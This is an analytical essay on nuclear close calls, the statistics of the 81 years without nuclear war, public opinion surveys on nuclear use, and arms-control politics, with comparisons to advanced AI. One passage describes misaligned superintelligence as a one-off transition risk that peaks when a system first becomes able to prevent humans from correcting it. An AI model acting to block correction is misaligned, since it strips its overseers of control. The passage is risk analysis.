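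American power also shaped the treaty's duration. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, and many members wanted to attach conditions to its renewal or extend it only for a fixed period. In 1995 American diplomats lobbied governments around the world and secured an indefinite extension without conditions. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the conference, the two Cold War superpowers had been unable to achieve this even together. The extension is still in force, although the period of American dominance that produced it has ended.

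Enforcement may weaken. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is weakening the cooperation the treaty has depended on. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the members most likely to reconsider are those that signed because they expected the great powers to stop their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons.

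## Close calls and what eighty-one years without nuclear war show

The NPT restrained governments that did not yet have nuclear weapons, but it did little to stop those that already had them from starting a nuclear war by mistake. The best evidence about that danger comes from close calls. People draw opposite conclusions from these incidents, partly because witness accounts and documents conflict about how close each one came to nuclear use.

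### Two incidents on 27 October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The Soviet Union had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships hunted them for days and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard one of the submarines, B-59. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997) describes temperatures of 50°C, foul air and fainting sailors. The crews had unreliable radio contact with Moscow and followed the crisis through fragments of American public broadcasts.

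B-59 surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it, shone searchlights and fired past the hull. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

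The evidence for this is good but second-hand. None of the men who reported Savitsky's order had witnessed the exchange on the tower, and one of them commanded a different submarine. Arkhipov did witness it, but in 1997 he did not mention a nuclear order or his own role. He said the searchlights had blinded the captain, who could not give orders until it was clear that the aircraft were not firing at the boat. Arkhipov had reason to play down the incident, because he was defending the navy against a newspaper article he considered a smear.

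The testimony supports the claim that an exhausted captain probably gave an order that could have led to a launch, and that a colleague talked him out of it within minutes. Nobody knows whether the crew would have fired, or how Kennedy would have responded. The archive's director went further than the testimony supports in 2002, telling reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* records.

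On the same day an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia because the northern lights hid the stars its pilot was using to navigate. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it, each carrying nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles (Cold War International History Project, 2024). The fighters never met, and the U-2 glided back to Alaska after running out of fuel. The next day Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber. The air force had armed the American fighters this way as part of its general alert, and no American leader had chosen to send nuclear weapons towards Soviet aircraft that day.

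### False alarms at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president aboard. Software that simulated an attack was running on a test computer and had somehow reached the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

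Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo that survives with William Odom's cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that the display contradicted the sensors. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. Brown wrote that officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes and put no nuclear forces on higher alert. However, according to documents that the National Security Archive released later, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account.

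Brown assured Carter that, under a new rule about connecting test computers, such an incident could not happen again. Seven months later, a different fault caused more false alarms at NORAD. A computer's routine messages should have reported "000" missiles, but it replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers checked the sensors and called off the alert. Engineers blamed a chip that cost 46 cents, but could not get it to fail again in tests. Brown then told Carter to expect more false alarms from unrelated faults.

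The best-known story about the false alarm of November 1979 is probably about the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute from waking the president at three in the morning when he learned that the attack was not real. The November alarm happened after breakfast, while the June alarm came at night.

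### The autumn of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, judged the alarm false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

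The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* states that Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors, and that this averted a panicked retaliation. By Petrov's own account, he did inform them, and told them the system had malfunctioned. It is also uncertain whether he averted retaliation, because Soviet commanders could have waited a few minutes for ground radar to confirm the attack, and the radar would have shown no missiles. But Soviet leaders were tense at the time, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

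That November NATO rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an annual exercise, Able Archer 83. In the usual account, Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

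*The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, challenges this account using archives from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. East German planners knew the exercise's script in advance. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war, and Soviet officers listened to NATO's launch channels and expected to recognise a real order. The KGB's computer project for detecting a surprise attack, often described as the source of the panic, was still in development, and its list of warning signs was not final until 1986. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came up.

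Part of the older account still holds. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), Soviet forces in Eastern Europe loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft, which they had not done during earlier exercises. American commanders would normally have put their own forces on alert in response. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, advised waiting for more information. According to Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021), he learned only afterwards that a whole Soviet air army had prepared for immediate use of nuclear weapons, and he was no longer sure what he would have advised if he had known.

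Both sets of evidence can be right, because commanders can prepare aircraft as a precaution while their political leaders expect no attack. Miles's documents are strong evidence that nobody in Moscow planned to strike first, but weaker evidence about what a nervous air army would have done if American forces had begun to prepare too. The Soviet military's own records, which could help settle that question, remain largely closed.

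### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian defences before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks before, but the radar crews had not been told. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on. Within minutes the radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

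Members of the Future of Life Institute have ranked this among the most frightening close calls because the alarm reached a president. But Russia was not in a crisis with the United States at the time, and Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack. Researchers at the London think tank Chatham House compare it with the two cases from 1983, partly to see how the political climate affects such judgements.

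### Safeguards or luck

The incidents did not all end for the same reason, and most ended for several reasons at once.

| Incident | Rule or procedure | Machine | Person | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Orders allowed firing only on command or under attack | None | Arkhipov calmed the captain | Arkhipov was on this boat and not another; an officer stood in the stairway |
| U-2 over Siberia, 1962 | None known | None | The pilot found his way out | The fighters never met |
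| NORAD, 1979 | Officers held a conference call to check the warning | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Officers believed the sensors over the display | No crisis was under way |
| Petrov, 1983 | Commanders could wait for radar | Radar would have shown nothing | Petrov judged the alarm false | Only five missiles appeared |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Reagan and other leaders stayed out of the exercise | Soviet listening posts heard no launch order | Perroots advised waiting | None clear |
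| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Norway gave notice, but it went astray | Radar tracked the rocket | Yeltsin waited | Relations were good |

The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, argues that no incident since 1945 came close to nuclear war, because the safeguards worked and leaders were cautious. The 1979 alarm fits this view, since independent sensors contradicted the false display almost immediately. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that the world has arguably faced no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

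The political scientist Scott Sagan takes the opposite view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little time to correct mistakes. Small faults combine in ways that designers did not foresee, and each added safeguard is another part that can fail. The false attack in 1979 came from a computer used to test the warning system. Sagan also argues that officials learn too little when they blame a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of the design. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

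Much of this disagreement depends on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose a false alarm has to get past four checks, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all four fail once in 10,000 alarms. But in a crisis, commanders are nervous, forces are on alert and messages arrive late, so the checks weaken together. If each now fails half the time, one alarm in 16 gets through. Tertrais's best examples come from calm periods, so they are limited evidence about the crises that worry Sagan.

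In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Benoît Pelopidas argues that experts overestimate how far anyone can control a nuclear crisis. He rejects the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution, and wants scholars to study luck as a cause in its own right. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), which he wrote with Patricia Lewis and two others, attributes several escapes to the decisions of individuals, often made in breach of protocol.

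Tertrais would count a sensible officer as one of the safeguards, while Pelopidas would say it was luck that this officer was on duty. The difference matters only if another officer would have acted differently. At NORAD many people reached the same judgement, so the outcome probably did not depend on any one of them. Aboard B-59 the outcome may well have depended on Arkhipov, who could as easily have sailed on one of the brigade's other three submarines.

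The archives therefore support neither position fully. They show that some famous stories are exaggerated, most clearly the idea that Soviet leaders nearly launched a first strike in November 1983. They also show that in October 1962 nuclear weapons were in the hands of people whom neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could reach quickly. Miles points out that with so few cases, reinterpreting one changes the overall assessment.

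The list of cases is also incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett treats known close calls as a lower bound, because governments keep others secret. One reader of the forum post *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* replied that American records usually become public after 25 years, while other nuclear-armed states disclose far less. The small number of known incidents since 1995 may therefore be due as much to secrecy as to a lower risk.

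Writers on AI have mostly adopted the view that luck helped prevent nuclear war. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), attributes the outcome of the early Cold War partly to "a great degree of luck". A 2026 Russian-language essay on the news site Minval uses the events of October 1962 to question whether hotlines and arms talks deserve the credit for 81 years without nuclear war.

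### What governments learned

Even if luck prevented nuclear war in 1962, governments may have needed less of it afterwards. During the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took about half a day to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. They updated the agreement in 1971, and a further protocol on messages about nuclear incidents took effect in 1977. The protocol seems to have remained secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

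Both sides also remembered smaller lessons. NORAD launched no fighters during the false alarms of June 1980, and the president's command aircraft taxied but stayed on the ground. In late November 1983, after 269 people had died on the Korean airliner, the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace.

Governments did not always use the hotline well. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, Brezhnev complained through his ambassador that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", a reply that a State Department adviser thought insulting. The Norwegian notice of 1995 was the kind of confidence-building measure that should have prevented an alarm, but it failed inside the Russian bureaucracy.

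Other changes increased the danger. In the late 1970s American planners adopted an option to launch missiles before an incoming attack landed. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, thought this weakened earlier safeguards. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if they lost contact with the leadership. Its designers wanted to guarantee a response to a surprise attack, but it left fewer people able to notice a mistake.

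### The arithmetic of 81 clean years

There is no agreement on the close calls, so the other available evidence is how long the world has gone without nuclear war. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, at *p*, and independent from year to year. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is then (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
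|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Almost certain |

A yearly risk of 10 per cent is therefore very hard to believe. A risk of 1 per cent is compatible with the record, although it would make nuclear war more likely than not within a century. The 3.6 per cent figure is a conventional cut-off: at that yearly risk, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of a record without nuclear war. This does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true risk is lower, because that probability also depends on how plausible each level of risk seemed beforehand.

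Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war from a period without one. It assumes that every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible at the start. After *n* years without an event, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2), which after 81 years is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. The starting assumption is strange, because it implies that in 1945 there was an even chance of nuclear war within a year. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, yields about 0.6 per cent. The estimates differ by a factor of two because 81 years is too little data to outweigh the choice of starting assumption.

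The assumption of a constant risk is doubtful too. Kennedy is said to have put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and negligible in every other year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 81 years was 67 per cent. A steady risk of 0.5 per cent a year gives almost the same result. The absence of nuclear war is therefore consistent with either a constant low risk or a single very dangerous fortnight, and the two imply different policies.

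### Why survivors see only survival

If 1,000 worlds each faced a 1 per cent yearly risk of a war that kills everyone, about 443 would still have inhabitants after 81 years. At a yearly risk of 3.6 per cent, about 51 would. In both cases, the remaining inhabitants would look back on 81 years without such a war, and nobody would be left in the other worlds to report a different history.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that it leads people to underestimate risks that would have destroyed them. Critics cite the philosopher John Leslie's story of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, although he could never have observed his own death. Critics conclude that humanity's survival is likewise evidence of low risk, because survival is more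 likely when the risk is low. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

Survivorship bias matters less for nuclear war than it might seem, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive. A war that killed one person in eight would still leave seven in eight to record it. The absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence that such attacks are uncommon. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because the record contains no smaller examples of extinction to count.

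### Published estimates

Some researchers break the path to war into steps and estimate each one, a method that engineers use for reactors and spacecraft. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, has long urged governments to apply it to deterrence. He acknowledges that a pump either works or fails, while crises come in every degree of severity. In 2008 he counted three events in 50 years that could have started a major crisis, or 6 per cent a year. One of the three became a crisis like Cuba. He then guessed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this would grow into full-scale war:

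0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

That is 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. The statistician Nate Silver has suggested 0.35 per cent for a large nuclear war. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere within ten years, including by terrorists, at 29 per cent on average. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of a nuclear event that kills more than ten million people by 2045. The median was 4.5 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting world events.

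| Estimate | Event | Approximate yearly risk | Chance of 81 clean years at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's experts (2005) | Any nuclear attack | 3.4% | 6% |
| Silver | Large nuclear war | 0.35% | 75% |
| Hellman (2008) | Full-scale war from a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 67–98% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2024) | More than ten million deaths | 0.2% | 85% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2024) | More than ten million deaths | 0.05% | 96% |

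The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, and an attack with one weapon is more likely than a war that kills millions. The remaining differences are mostly a matter of judgement. Lugar's experts were probably too pessimistic, or were thinking of dangers particular to 2005. We can't use the record to choose among the other estimates, because 81 years without such an event would be likely under any of them.

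### Recurring risk and a single transition

The danger of nuclear war recurs every year, so even a small risk adds up, but governments also have time to reduce it. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the chance of never having a nuclear war is about 82 per cent. If it stays at 1 per cent, nuclear war is certain eventually.

A transition risk is concentrated in one change, such as the first atomic test in July 1945. In 1942 Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that it could not, and they were right. But they had no earlier explosions to learn from, and nobody could have corrected the mistake if they had been wrong. Weapons designers did make a serious mistake before the oversized American test of 1954, when they overlooked a reaction in the fuel.

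Advanced AI could pose both kinds of risk. The use of AI to design pathogens, or a military crisis worsened by automated systems, could recur for as long as the technology exists. The nuclear record is a reasonable guide to these dangers, including its evidence that governments can learn from failures. Misalignment in a superintelligence looks more like a transition, because the danger is greatest when a system first becomes able to prevent people from correcting it. Many years of safe operation by weaker systems would provide little evidence about that moment, much as the years before 1945 provided none about nuclear war.

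Whether a risk is recurring or one-off affects how governments should use their time. Each year of delay in fixing a recurring risk adds danger, whereas delaying a one-off transition can reduce the danger if people use the extra years to prepare. A one-off risk of 10 per cent is as large as a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent that lasts for 105 years, but a government facing the one-off risk has to do nearly all its work beforehand.

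The comparison is less stark if AI advances through many generations of systems. Each generation might bring a small transition, and failures in one could help developers prepare for the next, as incidents with current AI systems already do to some extent. Ten generations with a 1 per cent risk each would carry a total risk of about 10 per cent. Developers could learn between generations only if the early failures were small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones to be informative.

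## Surveys of public fear and support for restraint

Extra time to prepare for a dangerous technology helps only if governments use it, and voters in a democracy could press them to do so. Researchers have asked people how much they fear nuclear war and whether they would approve of a nuclear attack. They have found that most people dislike nuclear weapons, but many would accept using them to save American soldiers' lives, and few treat nuclear war as an urgent political problem.

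### The nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a "nuclear taboo" has developed since 1945, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong even when it would bring a military advantage. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports her finding that American leaders felt the public's opposition acutely. In her account, this was one of the main reasons they did not use nuclear weapons against North Korea, China or North Vietnam. T. V. Paul describes a weaker "tradition" of non-use, in which leaders hold back partly to protect their reputations. Such leaders might use nuclear weapons if they expected little damage to their reputations.

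Polls about Hiroshima seem to support Tannenwald. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that in November 1945, 53.5 per cent of Americans approved of dropping both bombs on Japan, and another 22.7 per cent wished the United States had quickly used many more. By 2015 these figures had fallen to 28.5 and 2.9 per cent. But the 2015 respondents were judging an old attack on a country that had become an ally, and they did not have to weigh it against the lives of American soldiers.

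### Experiments on nuclear use

Survey experiments put people closer to that choice. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, so they can trace differences in the answers to differences in the story.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked survey respondents whether the president should use nuclear or conventional missiles to destroy a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear weapon. Both options would kill the same number of civilians. Few respondents chose nuclear missiles when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when nuclear missiles were twice as likely to work. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness. Respondents who opposed using them seemed to worry mostly that other countries would follow the example.

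*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated President Truman's 1945 choice in a survey. YouGov ran it in July 2015 with a representative sample of 620 Americans, according to Truthout's *Survey reveals public support for nuclear strikes*. In the scenario, Iran attacks an aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 Americans, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor, and a long war between the two countries follows. The president can either continue the invasion, in which 20,000 Americans would die, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering.

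*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version with 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024. The survey varied the number of soldiers who would die if the ground war continued.

| Study | Alternative to a nuclear strike | Civilians killed by the strike | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino | Invasion, 20,000 soldiers die | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Invasion, 20,000 soldiers die | 2 million | 47.7% |
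| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Ground war, military deaths not mentioned | 100,000 | 13.8% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Ground war, military deaths not mentioned | 2 million | 14.8% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Ground war, 40,000 soldiers die | 100,000 | 50.0% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Ground war, 40,000 soldiers die | 2 million | 35.9% |

The newer figures are lower, even with twice as many American soldiers at risk. But the later respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, better educated than average and chosen to include equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the difference doesn't show that Americans became more cautious after 2015. Comparisons within the 2024 survey do show a clear effect of military deaths. Even when only 100 soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth of respondents preferred to kill at least 100,000 civilians.

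Fewer than half of Sagan and Valentino's respondents preferred the strike that killed two million people, but about 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it, as The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) reports. Sagan called the approval figure the study's "most shocking finding", according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). The figure is better evidence of how readily people support a president in wartime than of what they would choose themselves.

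Support for a nuclear strike also depends on the available options. Sagan and Valentino offered some respondents a peace deal under which Iran's supreme leader would lose political power but remain a spiritual leader. Of these respondents, 41.1 per cent chose the deal, and support for the smaller nuclear strike fell to 40.3 per cent. Despite this large drop, many people still preferred killing 100,000 civilians to accepting a compromise. Preble interprets this as a desire for revenge, and the 2024 results are consistent with that. People with the most punitive views on matters such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people with the least punitive views.

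The 2024 survey also shows that an earlier question can influence a later answer. At the end, everyone could choose between the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 people and one that would kill two million. Of the people who had first considered only the smaller strike, 32.2 per cent chose one of the two strikes, compared with 40 per cent of those who had first considered only the larger one. Both groups had the same options, so the gap of about eight points comes from what they had seen before. A president whose advisers begin with the most destructive plan might be influenced in the same way.

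### How firm the answers are

Critics of these studies think a real debate would lower support. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment and found that reminding people of the rules against attacking civilians reduced support for bombing a city. Carpenter argued in *Americans are shockingly willing to kill civilians nope* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) that human rights groups and generals would supply such reminders in a real crisis. Smetana and colleagues cite other experiments in which vivid descriptions of a nuclear blast also reduced support, and in which Americans, Japanese and South Koreans showed little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea.

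In a real debate over a nuclear strike, people would hear arguments on both sides. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 study in which Sagan and Valentino gave respondents both kinds of argument. Most messages had little effect once people had heard a reply. A warning that an American strike might encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies still lowered support after a rebuttal. Legal and moral arguments had much less effect. This agrees with what Press and colleagues found in 2013. The public's restraint seems to depend more on fear of the consequences than on the moral horror that the word "taboo" suggests.

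Tannenwald's history could still be right, because she studied what leaders did, and leaders may have believed the public opposed nuclear use more firmly than it did. Logan (2025) argues in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* that the public knows and thinks little about nuclear weapons, which helps explain why its views differ from those of national security specialists. If public support for nuclear use is as high and changeable as the surveys suggest, avoiding nuclear war may depend on those specialists' restraint.

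But public opinion can influence officials. Smetana and colleagues asked 103 British members of parliament and more than 800 American and British government employees to imagine advising their national leader after an Iranian chemical attack on their country's troops. Some read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 per cent opposed it.

| Group | Would advise a nuclear strike if the public opposed it | If the public supported it |
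|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The result for members of parliament narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because so few took part. The government employees were also very different from the people who would advise a president. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that public opinion can restrain or encourage officials, depending on which way it leans. The effect was weaker when the enemy had already used a nuclear weapon.

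### Fear without political pressure

Public opinion can restrain a leader during a crisis, but it pushes governments to reduce the danger beforehand only if people care about the issue when no crisis is under way, and they usually don't. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) examined why Americans who feared nuclear war seldom named it when asked about the country's most important problems. The main reasons were that people saw nuclear war as a distant worry, while unemployment and inflation were already affecting them, and that they felt they could do nothing about it.

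The same pattern continued after the Cold War. FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) described a growing danger that the public gave little priority to reducing. Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* reported that, in October 2024, 32 per cent of Americans thought a nuclear war likely within three years. Their view was far more pessimistic than most published estimates of the risk. If a third of voters believed this and acted on it, nuclear weapons would dominate elections.

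### What the freeze movement achieved

Anti-nuclear activism faded after the 1963 test ban, in the years Boyer covers in *From Activism to Apathy*, but it revived in the early 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed a "freeze" in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and it gave people a way to act on their fear. In June 1982 perhaps a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states where they were on the ballot.

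The movement changed what politicians said before it changed what they built. In an April 1982 radio address, President Reagan told protesters that he was with them and that nobody could win a nuclear war, and the Shenzhen declaration repeated the latter point in 2026. Talks on long-range weapons began in June 1982. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Three weeks later it voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile. The House has 435 members, so at least 82 must have voted for both. Some supporters of the missile said they were backing it in return for Reagan's promise to negotiate more flexibly, a bargain similar to those that accompanied earlier treaties.

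The Senate rejected the freeze, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported it. Most people who favoured a freeze evidently did not base their vote on that issue. Their support was also conditional. In polls at the time, large majorities backed a freeze, but most people opposed one if the Soviet Union could cheat without being caught.

In late 1983, scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", and the television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on Kansas. Powell observes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that, despite the enormous attention both received, the public seems to have thought nuclear war no more imminent than before.

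The freeze movement probably made it politically harder for Reagan to refuse talks, and it helped members of Congress who wanted to limit the MX missile. But the United States never adopted the freeze, and the 1987 treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader. The episode suggests that public opinion has the most influence when fearful people make a specific demand and elected politicians are already divided over it. Even then, a government may respond by negotiating while it continues to build weapons.

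### Technological lock-in

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a *European Journal of International Relations* article that builds on Sears's work, offers a broader explanation of why societies tolerate such a danger. The first part of this explanation is that people initially disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity, and by the time most recognised the danger, governments had built alliances, armed services and military plans around the bomb, which made giving it up difficult and expensive. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do.

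Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less likely, although any such war would be far worse. Each generation enjoys the benefit and will probably escape the disaster, so most of the expected harm falls on later generations, who cannot yet vote.

This argument depends heavily on the size of the risk. At 1 per cent a year, a person with 50 years to live has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war, which is a large personal risk. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 5 per cent. A president with four years in office faces about a 4 per cent chance at the higher rate and 0.4 per cent at the lower. The argument therefore explains the behaviour of politicians better than that of young voters. For voters, Schuman's findings suggest a simpler explanation, that they put off thinking about a problem they can't solve.

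The article suggests its argument may also apply to AI. The first part fits well in one respect, since experts disagree about the danger while companies, armies and hundreds of millions of users come to depend on the technology. But abolishing nuclear weapons means dismantling something governments already rely on, whereas a limit on superintelligence could leave today's AI systems in use. Lock-in would come mainly from investors and governments that had already committed money because they expected more powerful systems.

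The second part fits less well. If superintelligence arrives within a few years and goes badly, the people who built it will be among the victims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building it would kill everyone, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes a company much richer, but one unknown rung sets off an explosion that kills everyone. The climbers are risking their own lives rather than leaving the danger to their descendants, and they keep going because each further step looks fairly safe and a rival may take it anyway. The article's argument would fit better if, as the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung suggest, aligning AI turns out to be a long and messy process rather than a problem to be solved once. AI would then carry a continuing risk, as nuclear deterrence does.

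### Opinion on AI

Polls on AI show a similar gap between worry and political priority. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In YouGov polls that year, about four in ten were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. But when Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned AI. These polls came before the advances of 2026, which may have made AI a more pressing issue for voters.

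Support for restraint is broad when pollsters ask about it directly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned a poll that autumn in which 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. In Britain, a January 2025 poll for ControlAI found 60 per cent in favour of banning AI that is smarter than humans. Campaigners chose the questions in the last two polls, but Gallup also found majority support for restraint.

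Wording affects these answers too. In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, YouGov found that around 60 per cent of Americans supported a pause. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question but told people that some experts opposed a pause, a smaller majority of 51 per cent supported it and 25 per cent were against.

None of these questions described an agreement that a rival country might break. That possibility turned most Americans against a nuclear freeze, and it would be central to any debate over a treaty with China. Sagan and Valentino's method of pairing each argument with a reply would test support for such a treaty better than a question about whether AI should be safe.

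## Theory of when rivals accept limits

Governments, like voters, fear that a rival would cheat on a treaty, but that only partly explains why they so seldom agree to limit their weapons. When two rivals build up their forces, they often end up with much the same balance of power as before, but poorer. They could have agreed on that balance at the start and kept the money. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 per cent of its output, on its armed forces, and agreed limits constrained little of that spending.

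Political scientists have tried to explain why rivals usually pass up these savings but occasionally accept limits. Their theories are useful for AI because rival governments have almost never limited AI by treaty but have long tried to limit ships, missiles and satellites.

### Why governments refuse inspections

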